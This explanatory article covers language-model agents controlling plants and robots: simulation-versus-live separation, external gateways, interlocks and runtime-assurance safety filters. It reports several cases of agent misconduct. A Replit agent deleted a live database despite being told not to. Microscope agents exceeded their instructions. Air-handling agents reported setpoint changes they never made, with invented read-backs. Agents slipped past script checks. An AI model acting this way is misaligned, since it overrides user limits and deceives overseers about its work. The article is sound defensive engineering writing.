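Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten tasks using a simulated Unitree G1, a robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts.

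GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. It succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts at the other seven tasks. No model could reliably load a dishwasher, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

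A success rate measured in simulation doesn't show how the robot would cope with delay. A simulator can pause while the model generates a response, as it did with the simulated heaters, but a real humanoid has to keep its balance in the meantime. Code that the model wrote in advance could handle balance and other fast movements, so the effect of delay depends on how much of the task needs a new decision from the model, which the success rate doesn't show either.

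The simulator may also inaccurately model friction, the weight of objects or the way cloth folds. With a real robot, even the five practice runs could do damage.

Ten attempts per task are also too few to establish industrial reliability. A robot that fails 10% of the time could well succeed in all ten, but on a conveyor with 1,000 carts a day it would misplace about 100 parts daily.

### Leaving fast control to a conventional controller

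*Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026), a study of computing infrastructure, notes that a control loop cannot respond faster than the language model inside it. It therefore has the model choose a configuration once per request and leaves continual adjustments to a fast, deterministic controller. The model then gets feedback only on the outcome of a whole run, which makes it harder to tell which part of a configuration caused a problem.

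A faster language model would help less than a conventional controller. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) describes a small model trained for simulated temperature control. Training raised its accuracy from 39.5% to 96.7%, and its response time was 14.7% shorter than GPT-4o's 4.5 seconds. For the process with a 120-second time constant, the shorter response time would raise the largest stable loop gain, Kp·K, from about 43 to 50. The limit for a conventional controller with a two-second delay would be 95.

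Anthropic similarly reports that language models mostly fail when they must drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained in advance. Predefined movements have to suit the task, however. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. When the model chose among predefined movements from text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at a simple test. When it controlled the robot from camera images, it reached 90% on a harder test, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. This result required adjustments for the model's delay.

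### Changing setpoints

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) compared an agent with PID and predictive control on a simulated distillation column, which separates two liquids by their boiling points. A predictive controller uses a model of the plant to calculate a series of moves, makes the first one, then recalculates. The agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, changed only the purity targets, every five minutes, and a predictive controller adjusted the column to meet them.

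Compared with predictive control alone, the agent had about a third of the accumulated error when the column had to reach a new target outside its normal operating conditions, but about ten times the error when the column had to hold its target despite a disturbance. A second model also handled disturbances badly. In a smaller test, adding the agent on top of PID control worsened the response to every disturbance.

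The right response to a disturbance is usually to keep the old target and let the controller correct the deviation. If the agent changes the target, the controller has to deal with that change as well. The agent abandoned the required purity altogether in six out of ten runs. Adding one line to the prompt cut this to none, but Rosenthal still recommends predictive control for everyday regulation and an agent only when the plant needs new targets.

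### Acting on events

An agent can also stay idle until something happens. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested this on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that researchers often use to compare control methods. Conventional proportional-integral controllers adjusted the valves every 36 seconds. The language model ran when a new alarm went off or two hours had passed, with at least 15 minutes between decisions.

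The model could change nine setpoints, switch on control loops that engineers had already built, start one of four approved procedures, shut the plant down or do nothing. It could not move a valve. Each accepted action took effect after a simulated delay of three minutes. A slow answer matters much less on this schedule, but a fixed delay does not test what happens when a model service takes ten minutes or fails to respond.

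Four model configurations from three families kept the plant running through almost every disturbance that would otherwise have shut it down. They also found some causes that a table of rules missed. But the plant's full set of conventional controls also kept it running through the same kinds of disturbance, without a language model. Alhazmi had switched some of those controls off at the start, as operators sometimes do, and the models could switch them back on. Part of the models' success may therefore have come from controls that engineers had already designed.

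The models also intervened in disturbances that would have corrected themselves, abandoned correct diagnoses, and made successive changes that destabilised the liquid level in one vessel. They made these mistakes even though the forecasts started from the plant's exact state and included the active disturbance, which no real twin could do. Better forecasts alone would therefore not prevent such mistakes.

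Events can also trigger a slow planner in robotics. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-6 Astra chooses a subgoal, π0.5 carries it out, and a small third model detects when it is complete. π0.5, the fast controller, keeps acting on new images until the subgoal is complete or another event requires a new plan. On a set of tasks that require memory, the system succeeded in 79% of runs and called GPT-6 Astra an average of 3.6 times per run.

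### Tuning a controller in advance

A language model can choose the gains of a PID controller and then let the controller run by itself. *When control meets large language models* (2026) distinguishes tuning before the plant starts from tuning during operation. During operation, the model receives the current gains and performance measures, then proposes new gains. If the heater's controller has a two-second delay, the largest stable Kp·K stays near 95 even if the language model takes a minute to choose the gains.

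Ordinary software can test each proposal. In ControlAgent, a system covered by that overview, language models design controllers and a Python program evaluates them. The models receive the results and revise their designs until one meets the requirements or they reach the limit on attempts.

*A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) applies explicit acceptance criteria to processes with dead time. It also trains a small model that can run locally, which avoids the delays, charges and data-sharing of a hosted service. The training rewards verified stability and performance, because a model trained only to copy known gains might not learn what keeps a loop stable.

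A good test must use the correct dead time. A proposed Kp·K of 30 is comfortably below the limit with a dead time of 2 seconds, but almost five times the limit with a dead time of 34 seconds. Tuning during operation adds another risk because every bad set of gains reaches the running plant unless software rejects it first.

### Writing PLC code and verifying it

An agent that writes control code is outside the fast loop, but engineers need to find its mistakes before the code runs. LLM4PLC, an early system from 2024, generated code in a standard PLC language and checked it for errors with a compiler and a model checker. The language model then revised the code with guidance from a user.

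A model checker searches the states a program can reach for one that breaks a stated requirement, such as "the heater must be off when the tank is empty". A program with 20 on/off inputs has more than a million possible input combinations in a single cycle, and some faults appear only after a particular series of cycles, so ordinary tests can easily miss them. When a model checker finds a fault, it can return the sequence of inputs that leads to it, which helps a person or a language model repair the code.

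Engineers already used these tools on human-written code. According to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), the physics laboratory CERN has used one of them, PLCverif, in production since 2019. PLCverif includes standard patterns for requirements, so engineers do not have to write them in formal logic.

Newer systems verify the agent's code before delivery. *SemaPLC* (2026) describes agents that work on whole PLC projects and track which version passed the checks and whether it is ready for delivery. Without this record, an agent could edit the code after the checks and deliver an unverified version. *Trace2ST* (2026) combines generation and verification to recover a PLC's program from recordings of its inputs and outputs. This could help owners of old equipment whose original code is lost, but a recording cannot show how the old program would have responded to a situation that never occurred.

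Verification covers only written requirements. A heater program can satisfy the rule about an empty tank and still control the temperature badly. If it uses a Kp·K of 30 on a loop with 34 seconds of dead time, the temperature will swing more and more widely even though the code runs as written.

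## Keeping simulated and real commands apart

Engineers who have tested an agent on a simulated pump want to run it unchanged on the real one, because any software they rewrote in between would be untested. Developers therefore put both pumps behind one interface, so that the agent sends the same "70% speed" command to either. The test then covers all the software above the interface. But the command no longer shows which pump will turn, and a single setting may be all that determines whether it reaches the real one.

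### One interface for two machines

ros2_control works this way. It belongs to the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of open-source robot software, and connects controllers to motors and sensors. A controller writes commands to named interfaces and reads the robot's state from others, while a configuration file determines what lies behind them. For a real robot, that is a driver for its motors. ros2_control's *Mock Components* describes a stand-in that copies each command into the matching state, so a joint told to go to 1.2 radians reports that it is at 1.2 radians. Developers can also make the stand-in stop responding, to imitate a broken connection, or have it pass on invented sensor readings. It shows whether the software is connected properly but not how the robot would move, since a copied number never sticks or overshoots.

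A single launch argument can determine whether commands go to a stand-in or a real robot. For Universal Robots' arms, the ROS documentation gives a launch command that contains the robot's network address and the argument `use_fake_hardware:=true`. Without that argument, the same command connects to the arm at that address. The manufacturer also offers a closer imitation, URSim, which ROS's *Simulation* describes as equivalent from the driver's perspective. This makes URSim good for testing, but it also means the driver cannot distinguish it from an arm that could injure someone.

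Osprey, the framework behind the Advanced Light Source's assistant, makes the same trade-off. According to Osprey's *Add a Connector*, developers begin with a mock connection that needs no hardware. To use the real control system, they change `type: mock` to `type: epics` in a configuration file and fill in the facility's addresses. The agent's code stays the same, which an earlier guide, Osprey's *Control System Integration*, presents as a benefit.

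The newer guide also includes an example in which an environment variable determines which connection the tests use. If `USE_REAL_CONNECTOR` is 1, they connect to the real control system. The setting lasts until someone clears it or closes the terminal window, so if a developer sets it for a supervised test in the morning and runs the routine tests in the same window after lunch, those will also connect to the real machine. Osprey blocks writes unless someone has enabled them, so in most cases the routine tests could only read values. But if the developer had enabled writes for the morning's test, the routine tests could move equipment.

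The mock connection also accepts any channel name, which weakens it as a test. A program that requests `ANY:MADE:UP:NAME` receives a value with units. An agent that gets a name wrong would therefore pass, although on the real machine that name might not exist or might belong to another device.

Simulated EPICS servers can give developers a stricter test. Osprey's *Soft IOC Custom Backends* explains how to build servers whose readings drift and whose faults appear at chosen moments. These servers have a fixed list of channels, so a request with a wrong channel name fails. However, an EPICS program usually finds a channel by broadcasting its name and connecting to the first server that answers. If a simulated server and a real one use the same channel name on the same network, a command meant for the simulation can go to the real server because it answered first.

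### A test command that reaches the real system

A well-known failure of this kind happened in July 2025, in software with no hardware involved. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran commands that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases.

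Lemkin's instruction was clear, but it was only text in a conversation. The agent's connection allowed it to delete live data, so the data were safe only as long as the agent complied. A pump would be at the same risk if a developer told an agent to "use the simulator only" but left it with a working connection to the plant. Engineers also can't restore a pump from a backup after it runs dry and damages its seals.

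### Simulated data taken for live readings

Simulated data can also be mistaken for real data and lead to real actions. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the military command that watches for missile attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet attack on the United States. Fighter aircraft took off. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981), the US General Accounting Office attributed the alarm to test data that had entered the live warning system by mistake. NORAD later moved such testing to a separate facility.

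The test data were convincing because they were designed to imitate an attack, and the screens displayed them as they would a real one. The officers discovered the mistake by checking a source that the test data had not passed through, since studying the screens more carefully would not have revealed it.

A half-changed configuration could cause the same trouble. Osprey has one block of settings for present values and another for the archive of past values, and either can be real or synthetic. If an engineer had switched the first block to the real machine but forgotten to switch the second from synthetic data, the assistant in the Advanced Light Source experiment would have worked out the range of each magnet gap from invented numbers, then written a script to move real magnets through those ranges. The operator who had to approve the script might have noticed, but the ranges could have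 looked ordinary.

Du and colleagues at the Advanced Photon Source recommend that every reading carry its source and time. Software can then reject a simulated value where a live one is required. Before a real command goes out, every value used for the plant's present state should be live and recent. Elsewhere the software has to allow simulated and live values together, because a digital twin must compare its forecasts with measurements.

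### What each barrier stops

Suppose engineers call the cooling-water pump P101. They can put several barriers between the simulated pump and the real one, but each leaves a different gap.

The simplest way to keep simulated and real commands apart is to give the simulator and the plant different network addresses and have each accept only its own account. If an engineer enters the plant's address in a test by mistake, the plant refuses the login. This fails if the agent's program holds both sets of credentials, because it can then log in to either system. Du and colleagues would keep credentials inside the service that needs them, where the agent can't reach them. The strength of the login also matters. The EPICS documentation describes that system's access security as "basic protection against unintended manipulation", so it may stop a mistake but shouldn't be relied on against a program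 that searches for ways around it.

A separate network stops even a command with the right address and password, because the test computer has no route to the plant. The usual gap is a forgotten connection, such as a laptop plugged into both networks. Separation also conflicts with a digital twin's need for live data from the plant.

A one-way data link can resolve that conflict. In the common optical version, the plant's end has a light source and the twin's end has only a detector. Readings can leave the plant, but no command can return, whatever software runs on the twin's side. Most programs read a value by first sending a request, which cannot cross the link, so engineers have to adapt the protocol. A program at the plant has to send copies of the readings without waiting for requests. The link also makes the twin a digital shadow in Kritzinger and Karner's sense. That suits an agent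 that gives advice, but an agent that runs the pump needs another path for its commands.

Distinct device names help when the other barriers fail. If the simulated setpoint is `SIM:P101:SPEED` and the real one is `P101:SPEED`, a test command that reaches the plant network by mistake refers to a channel that does not exist there. The test becomes slightly less representative, because the agent uses one name in the simulation and another on the pump. A program could add or remove the prefix automatically, but if it relied on a mode setting to do so, that setting would become the weak point again.

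A read-only default protects equipment when a developer forgets to configure write access. Osprey treats a missing `writes_enabled` setting as false, so forgetting it only makes the agent's writes fail. Plant SCADA, a supervisory system for industry, enables writes by default. According to AVEVA's *[Client]ReadOnly* (2023), a setting can prevent one of its client programs from writing to any device, which is useful while that client is being developed. Enabling writes by default is understandable because a supervisory client exists to operate equipment, but a developer who forgot to change the setting while testing an agent would leave the plant exposed to the agent's writes.

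Permissions that expire automatically keep access from lasting longer than needed. An engineer may give an agent write access for a Tuesday afternoon test and forget to remove it. If the permission expires after an hour, a mistaken command on Wednesday fails. Du and colleagues similarly propose that the lock reserving an instrument for one user should record its owner and what it covers, expire safely if the owner's program fails, and allow an operator to revoke it. They add that an agent's memory of an earlier approval must not authorise a later action.

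If the agent's permission expires while the pump is speeding up, the agent can no longer slow it down, so the pump's own controller must be able to finish the change or return to a safe speed. A computer that the agent cannot control should enforce the expiry time, because otherwise a change to the agent's clock could extend the permission.

### A gateway outside the agent's software

Most of the settings described so far can be stored on the agent's own computer. Osprey's *Architecture Overview* describes a check that blocks every write while `writes_enabled` is false, including writes from scripts the agent runs. The same configuration file contains `writes_enabled` and the choice between mock and real connections, so an agent that could edit the file could change both.

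Checks that inspect an agent's code can miss some write commands. Osprey's earlier guide describes searching generated Python for text such as `epics.caput(`, the call that writes a value, so that a person can review the script before it runs. This catches the usual way to write to a channel, but a script could also start the separate `caput` program from the command line, which that search would miss. An agent may do this without bad intent, by trying a second method after the first one fails.

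In September 2026, Du and colleagues recommended putting the boundary in a dedicated EPICS gateway for agents. A gateway is a program on a separate computer that receives requests for process variables and passes on the ones its rules allow. For pump P101, the rules might look like this:

- `P101:FLOW` and `P101:PRESSURE`: the agent may read them.
- `P101:SPEED`: the agent may read it, and may write it only while a particular job is running.
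- Every other channel: not available.

Suppose the agent rewrites its own code, sets `writes_enabled` to true and opens a new EPICS connection from a script. If it then tries to open a valve, the gateway still refuses the request, because it would write to a channel that is not on the list. The agent has changed only its own computer, and the gateway's rules are on another one. The same holds if engineers replace the language model or install a badly written tool. Du and colleagues therefore consider the gateway the most robust place to separate reading from writing, with checks in the agent's tools as a second layer. The gateway can also log agents' requests separately from everyone else's and limit how fast they arrive.

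This works only if the gateway is the agent's sole route to the equipment. On a computer connected directly to the control network, a script could broadcast the pump's channel name and get a response from the pump's server, bypassing the gateway. A firewall has to block that path. The agent must also have no account that can change the gateway's rules, and no access to another computer, such as an operator's workstation, with more permissions than the agent has.

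Even a perfect gateway cannot detect that a command was meant as a test. If the rules allow writes to `P101:SPEED`, a command that the agent meant for the simulator but sent to the gateway will change the real pump's speed. The gateway can only confine such mistakes to the few channels and periods in which engineers have allowed writes. The limits on each value determine whether a speed of 70% is acceptable.

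### Read-only and write-enabled modes

A useful step between simulation and full operation is to let the agent read the real plant without being able to change it. The agent then has to handle noise, missing values and real channel names, which a mock connection leaves out. Engineers can record what the agent would have done and compare it with what the operators did, but they can't learn how the agent's choices would have turned out, because the later readings reflect the operators' actions.

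At the Advanced Light Source, read-only access is the default, and Hellert and colleagues describe a separate write-enabled mode for scripts that operate the machine. In the magnet-gap experiment, only the scan script needed this mode. The calculation and plotting scripts could run read-only, so a mistake in the plotting code could not affect a magnet.

The Advanced Photon Source has more reason to limit write access on its accelerator than at its experimental stations. Each station can have its own tools and permissions, but they all depend on the accelerator, which has a single control system. Agents mostly perform read-only tasks there. Where they can write, software checks each command against a list of permitted channels. Du and colleagues report that agents currently operate equipment only within well-defined measurement procedures.

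An agent sometimes has to write to a control system before it can read the data it needs. Some of the accelerator's signals change too fast for the facility to archive continuously, so its instruments capture them only on request. To trace an unwanted 60 Hz motion of the beam, an agent had to configure and fire a data-acquisition trigger. A rule against all writes would prevent such a diagnosis, but a gateway could permit writes to the trigger and block writes to the magnets.

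### Why the agent's belief should not matter

An agent can be wrong about whether it is controlling a simulation or the real pump. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models in computer-security tests have sometimes treated real systems as part of a simulated exercise. It is therefore not enough to tell the agent which mode it is in and instruct it to experiment freely in simulation and take care on the real pump.

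Better reasoning would not fully solve this, because the agent may have no evidence of whether it is controlling a simulator or real equipment. Developers give the simulator the same interface, similar noise and realistic delays to make tests representative, which removes the clues that could reveal it. A statement in the prompt is also unreliable if it is entered separately from the connection settings, because an engineer can switch the connection to the real pump and leave "this is a simulation" in place. A stray instruction in a maintenance log could also lead the agent to conclude that an exercise is under way.

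An agent may also mistake a simulated pump for a real one and refuse a risky manoeuvre that the engineers wanted to test. If an agent behaves more carefully because it suspects that it is in a test, its results will make it look safer than it would be on the plant.

The agent's credentials, its network route and the gateway's rules should therefore determine what it can move, since they stay the same whatever it believes. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly concludes that containment in tests of computer-security skills should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its boundaries. Engineers should still describe the agent's surroundings to it truthfully, since that helps it plan and report its work. Software can generate the description from the connection in use, so that the two match. If the description is still wrong, the error should not let the agent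 move anything it otherwise couldn't.

### One pump in three modes

For pump P101, the three modes could look like this:

| | Simulation | Read-only | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's computer | On a test network with no route to the plant | On a monitoring network | On a network whose only route to the plant is the gateway |
| Address | `sim-gateway`, port 5064 | `read-gateway`, port 5064 | `write-gateway`, port 5065 |
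| Account | `agent-sim` | `agent-read` | `agent-write`, issued for one job |
| Name of the speed setpoint | `SIM:P101:SPEED` | `P101:SPEED` | `P101:SPEED` |
| Readings | From the simulator, marked "simulated" | From the real pump, marked "live" | From the real pump, marked "live" |
| Permitted writes | Any simulated channel | None | `P101:SPEED` only |
| End of write permission | None needed | No permission to end | 30 minutes after it starts |
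| Effect of ordering 70% speed | The simulated pump speeds up | The gateway refuses, and the software records the order as a proposal | The real pump speeds up, if the order passes the other checks |

Three separate mistakes would not be enough for a simulated command to move the real pump. Suppose an engineer pastes the live address into the simulation's settings. The connection fails because the test computer has no route to that address. If somebody has also plugged the computer into the plant's network, the gateway rejects the `agent-sim` account. If the account is wrong as well, the gateway still rejects the command because its target, `SIM:P101:SPEED`, is not on the gateway's list.

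That holds only if the engineers make these settings separately. A start-up script that fills in the address, the account and the name from one variable called `mode` is convenient, but one wrong word would change all three and leave only the network to protect the pump. The engineers should therefore not store the live account on the test computer.

In live mode, the barriers between simulation and plant are deliberately open, so an agent that mistakes the plant for a simulation ten minutes into a 30-minute job can still change the pump's speed for the remaining 20 minutes. It cannot open a valve or start a second pump, and an operator can revoke its account before the 30 minutes end.

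## Limits enforced outside the agent

An agent with permission to change a real pump's speed can still choose a harmful speed. Du and colleagues at the Advanced Photon Source therefore recommend treating an agent that controls instruments as a fallible operator, not as a safety controller. Plant designers expect operators to enter a wrong number sometimes, so they build in limits that hold whatever the operator does. An agent's prompt can describe those limits but can't enforce them, because the model may misread or misapply them.

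### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) measured how well agents could run a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip over it. The tip sits on a small flexible beam called a cantilever, and a careless movement can damage the tip or the sample.

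The AILA system has a planner that passes each request to one of two agents. One writes and runs Python code to control the microscope, and the other analyses images. The benchmark, AFMBench, contains 100 tasks, such as withdrawing the tip or capturing an image and finding its highest point. Of these, 66 require the agent that controls the microscope. Four models from 2024 attempted each task three times.

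GPT-4o did best, completing 65% of the tasks in all three attempts. It made errors in 29% of its 300 attempts. Most of these were faulty code, but in 17 attempts (5.7%) it failed to follow its instructions. The other three models made errors in 52% to 67% of attempts.

The preprint *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025) includes the log of one such failure. The user asked GPT-4o only to change the cantilever type in the microscope's software. It did so, then moved the tip towards the sample and started a scan. Its prompt allowed it to approach the sample only "if directed to do so", but also listed approaching and scanning as steps for capturing an image, so the model may have carried out the whole list automatically. Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and saw it in other models too.

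Software could have prevented the movement by making the approach command unavailable during that task. A range check would not have helped, because every command was valid. Mandal and colleagues gave AILA a weaker protection by withholding the documentation for delicate operations such as laser alignment. This makes a mistake less likely but does not block a command the model can generate without the documentation.

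Newer models follow instructions better. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), agents could still break the rules of simulated tasks, such as delivering packages, even when reminded of them at every step. However, the study deliberately excluded the most capable models, which would have broken the rules only rarely. Even rare violations matter in a plant that runs all day. An agent that makes one decision a minute and breaks a rule once in 10,000 decisions will do so about once a week.

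### Layers of protection around a tank

Suppose an agent controls the flow of water into a tank with a floor area of 2 m². The water must not rise above 3 m, and the rim is at 3.3 m. The inlet valve can admit up to 0.03 m³ per second. Engineers can add several layers of protection to prevent the agent's requests from making the tank overflow.

The layer nearest the agent is the tool code, the ordinary software that carries out its calls. It can reject an inflow above 0.03 m³/s, a change that is too large, or a command that comes too soon after the last one. Du and colleagues say such checks should fail closed. If the level reading is missing, for example, the software should refuse to open the valve.

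Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested checks of this kind on a real air-handling plant in South Korea. Agents had to raise either the temperature or the humidity of a test chamber, and could change one setpoint per run. Before each write, the software checked that:

- the setpoint was on the list for that run;
- the value was in range;
- no person had recently changed anything;
- the change was within limits on its size, on the total per hour and per run, and on the time since the last change.

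It then wrote the value, read it back and recorded the result.

The agents sent 61 commands over 14 runs, and the software refused 25. Fifteen of these named a setpoint that was off limits, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Joo and Kim had told the agents the goal but not the limits, so the agents were not disobeying instructions. The refusals show how often a reasonable-looking plan can involve equipment that the agent should leave alone. The agents still reached the target range in 12 of the 14 runs.

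In at least four runs, the agents reported setpoint changes that they had never made. One agent sent no commands for three hours and ten minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with invented read-back values. Operators should therefore rely on the log of the software that sends the commands rather than the agents' reports.

The next layer is the tank's controller, a PLC. It can cap the inflow and limit how fast the valve moves, whichever program sent the command. Du and colleagues prefer to put limits in the PLC or the equipment's built-in software, and use tool code only when neither is possible.

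An interlock might keep the inlet valve shut while the tank's inspection hatch is open. Engineers can program an interlock into the PLC, or they can wire it directly so that opening the hatch cuts the power that holds the valve open.

All of this could fail at once if the PLC's level sensor sticks at 2.5 m, because the controller would keep filling the tank. An independent safety system has its own sensor, controller and valve. Here it might close a second, spring-loaded valve when the level reaches 3.05 m. Safety standards rate such systems by how reliably they act when needed. *Towards Agentic AI on Particle Accelerators* (Sulc, Hellert and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes that an accelerator's existing systems for protecting people and equipment stay independent of any agents added later.

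The last layer is mechanical. An overflow pipe at 3.2 m needs no sensors, software or electricity to carry water to a basin. Pressure-relief valves and the end stops on a moving stage work the same way.

These layers differ in what happens if the agent's computer is compromised, meaning that an intruder or the agent itself can run any program on it.

| Layer | With the agent's computer compromised | What else could defeat it |
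|---|---|---|
| Checks in tool code | Fail if they run on that computer; hold if they run on another one that is its only route to the plant | Limits that are wrong or missing |
| Limits in the PLC | Hold, unless that computer can reprogram the PLC | A faulty level sensor |
| Interlock | Holds if hard-wired; otherwise the same as the PLC | A stuck hatch switch |
| Independent safety system | Holds, unless that computer can reach its settings | A stuck valve that nobody has tested |
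| Overflow pipe | Holds | A blockage, or more water than the pipe can carry |

The EPICS gateway described earlier runs its check on another computer, so it belongs with the second case in the table's first row. Du and colleagues also recommend running the agent's code under an account with few privileges, in an environment that exposes only the files and network services it needs. This reduces the harm bad code can do on the computer, but it doesn't replace limits on the equipment.

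### Switching to a fallback controller

A limit on level alone doesn't account for how fast the tank is filling. At 2.9 m the water is still within its limit. But if water is entering at 0.03 m³/s and the inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close at a steady rate, another 0.3 m³ will enter before the valve shuts, raising the level by 15 cm to 3.05 m.

Runtime assurance is a family of methods for intervening while harm can still be prevented. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of a car moving at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit the wall, but no driver could stop it in time.

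In the version called the Simplex architecture, a monitor checks the agent's commands and hands control to a simple fallback controller while recovery is still possible. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, can keep the plant within its limits from then on. The switching condition is:

switch if F(x, u) is not in R

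Here x is the plant's current state, u is the agent's command, F predicts the state at the next check, and R is the set of recoverable states. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses this kind of one-step prediction for a mobile robot.

For the tank, the fallback closes the inlet valve. At full inflow, the water rises another 15 cm while the valve closes, so the tank is recoverable up to 2.85 m. If the monitor checks once a second, the water rises 1.5 cm between checks, so the monitor must switch to the fallback when the level passes 2.835 m. At a sixth of that inflow, the valve is already nearer to shut and closes in about 3.3 seconds, so the agent can keep filling to about 2.99 m.

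The US Air Force uses the same principle with human pilots to stop aircraft from hitting the ground. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS predicted a collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It did not need to determine why the pilot had failed to act.

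Engineers cannot verify a language model the way they verify a valve controller, but they can verify the monitor and the fallback once, then replace the model without repeating the work. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the fallback need not do the same job as the controller it takes over from. It can abandon the production target as long as it keeps the plant safe.

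The fallback's action must be safe for the rest of the plant too. Closing the tank's inlet could raise the pressure in the supply pipe if an upstream pump keeps running. For similar reasons, Auto GCAS has rules that prevent it from activating in some situations, such as aerial refuelling.

Engineers often cannot calculate the full set of recoverable states, so they use a smaller set that they can prove safe. The monitor then intervenes earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) presents a method that reduces these early interventions by choosing among several fallback controllers and calculating the safe region for the current conditions. In tests that included a physical robot, the system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults.

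### Watchdogs and smooth handover

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex protects the plant only if the monitor and the fallback run in every control cycle. An operating-system crash that stops either one removes the protection, so neither should depend on the agent's computer.

A watchdog timer detects such a crash. The monitor sends a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, that restarts the timer. If the timer runs out, separate hardware closes the valve. The wait uses up some of the safety margin. If the watchdog acts two seconds after the last heartbeat, the level in the tank can rise 3 cm at full inflow, so the switching level has to come down from 2.835 m to 2.82 m.

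The agent also needs a watchdog, but with a longer timeout. An agent that takes 34 seconds to decide would keep triggering a two-second timer. The agent's heartbeat should also depend on completed decisions, because a background program could otherwise keep sending heartbeats while the call to the language model hangs.

When the fallback takes over in an emergency, the plant may need an abrupt change in control output. In other cases, such as a lost connection to the model, an abrupt change can itself disturb the plant. Suppose an agent is holding a heater at 60 °C by setting its power to 40%. If a PID controller takes over with its integral term at zero, it turns the heater off because the error is also zero. Software can prevent this by setting the integral term so that the controller's first output is also 40%, a technique called bumpless transfer.

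If the monitor returns control to the agent as soon as the tank is recoverable again, the agent may repeat its command and trigger the fallback a second later. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this rapid switching, called chatter, can wear out actuators. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* requires a minimum time under the fallback, long enough for the plant to settle. A stricter design waits for an operator to return control. Either way, the software should discard any command the agent produced before the switch, because it was based on old readings.

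### Reducing a command with a control barrier function

Simplex replaces the agent's command completely, whereas a safety filter changes it only as much as necessary to keep the system safe. The size of that change is commonly calculated with a control barrier function.

For the tank, the barrier function b is the room left below the limit:

b = 3 − L

where L is the level in metres. The filter allows b to shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero:

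db/dt ≥ −α·b

The constant α sets how quickly the tank may use up the remaining room. With no outflow, the level rises at a rate of q/A, where q is the inflow and A is the tank's floor area. Because b falls as fast as the level rises, the condition becomes:

q ≤ α·A·(3 − L)

Suppose that the level is 2.5 m, α is 0.01 per second, and the agent requests 0.03 m³/s. The largest permitted inflow is

0.01 × 2 × (3 − 2.5) = 0.01 m³/s

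The filter therefore cuts the request from 0.03 to 0.01 m³/s. A request for 0.005 m³/s would have passed through unchanged.

The permitted inflow shrinks as the tank fills. After 100 seconds at the maximum permitted inflow, the level is about 2.82 m and the permitted inflow has fallen to 0.0037 m³/s. The level keeps approaching 3 m without passing it, whereas the inflow the agent originally requested would have filled the tank to 3 m in 33 seconds. A larger α would fill the tank faster. At 0.03 per second, for example, the filter would initially allow the full request, but the valve would then have to close more quickly as the level approached 3 m.

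The calculation assumes that the filter updates the inflow continuously. If the filter instead holds each value until the next update, the updates must be less than 1/α, or 100 seconds, apart to keep the tank level below 3 m. A PLC could easily update that often.

Hobbs and colleagues say that filters of this kind avoid the chattering of a switch but require more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, however, lists chattering among the disadvantages of safety filters. Whether a filter chatters probably depends on its implementation, so engineers should test it with the actual valve.

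### When the guarantee fails

The water is mathematically guaranteed to stay below 3 m if the tank matches the equation. Hobbs and colleagues stress that such a guarantee no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from its model.

If the level sensor reads 10 cm too low, the filter will let the real level approach 3.1 m. If engineers know the maximum error, they can allow for it by setting the filter's limit to 2.9 m, using a margin as in the 350 K example. They cannot do this for an error they have not anticipated, such as a sensor that sticks.

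An unexpected inflow is worse. If a leaking valve on another pipe adds 0.005 m³/s while the filter allows its maximum inflow, the water level passes 3 m after about 110 seconds. Closing the inlet doesn't stop the rise, because the leak keeps adding water that has no way out. The filter's equation could account for the leak, but the filter would also need to control a drain to hold the level.

The guarantee also assumes that the valve delivers the flow the filter commands. If the valve jams open, the filter can't control the inflow, even if it calculates the right value. The independent safety system can still work because it has its own sensor and valve, as can the overflow pipe, which doesn't need a sensor or a valve.

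### Exclusive locks and operator override

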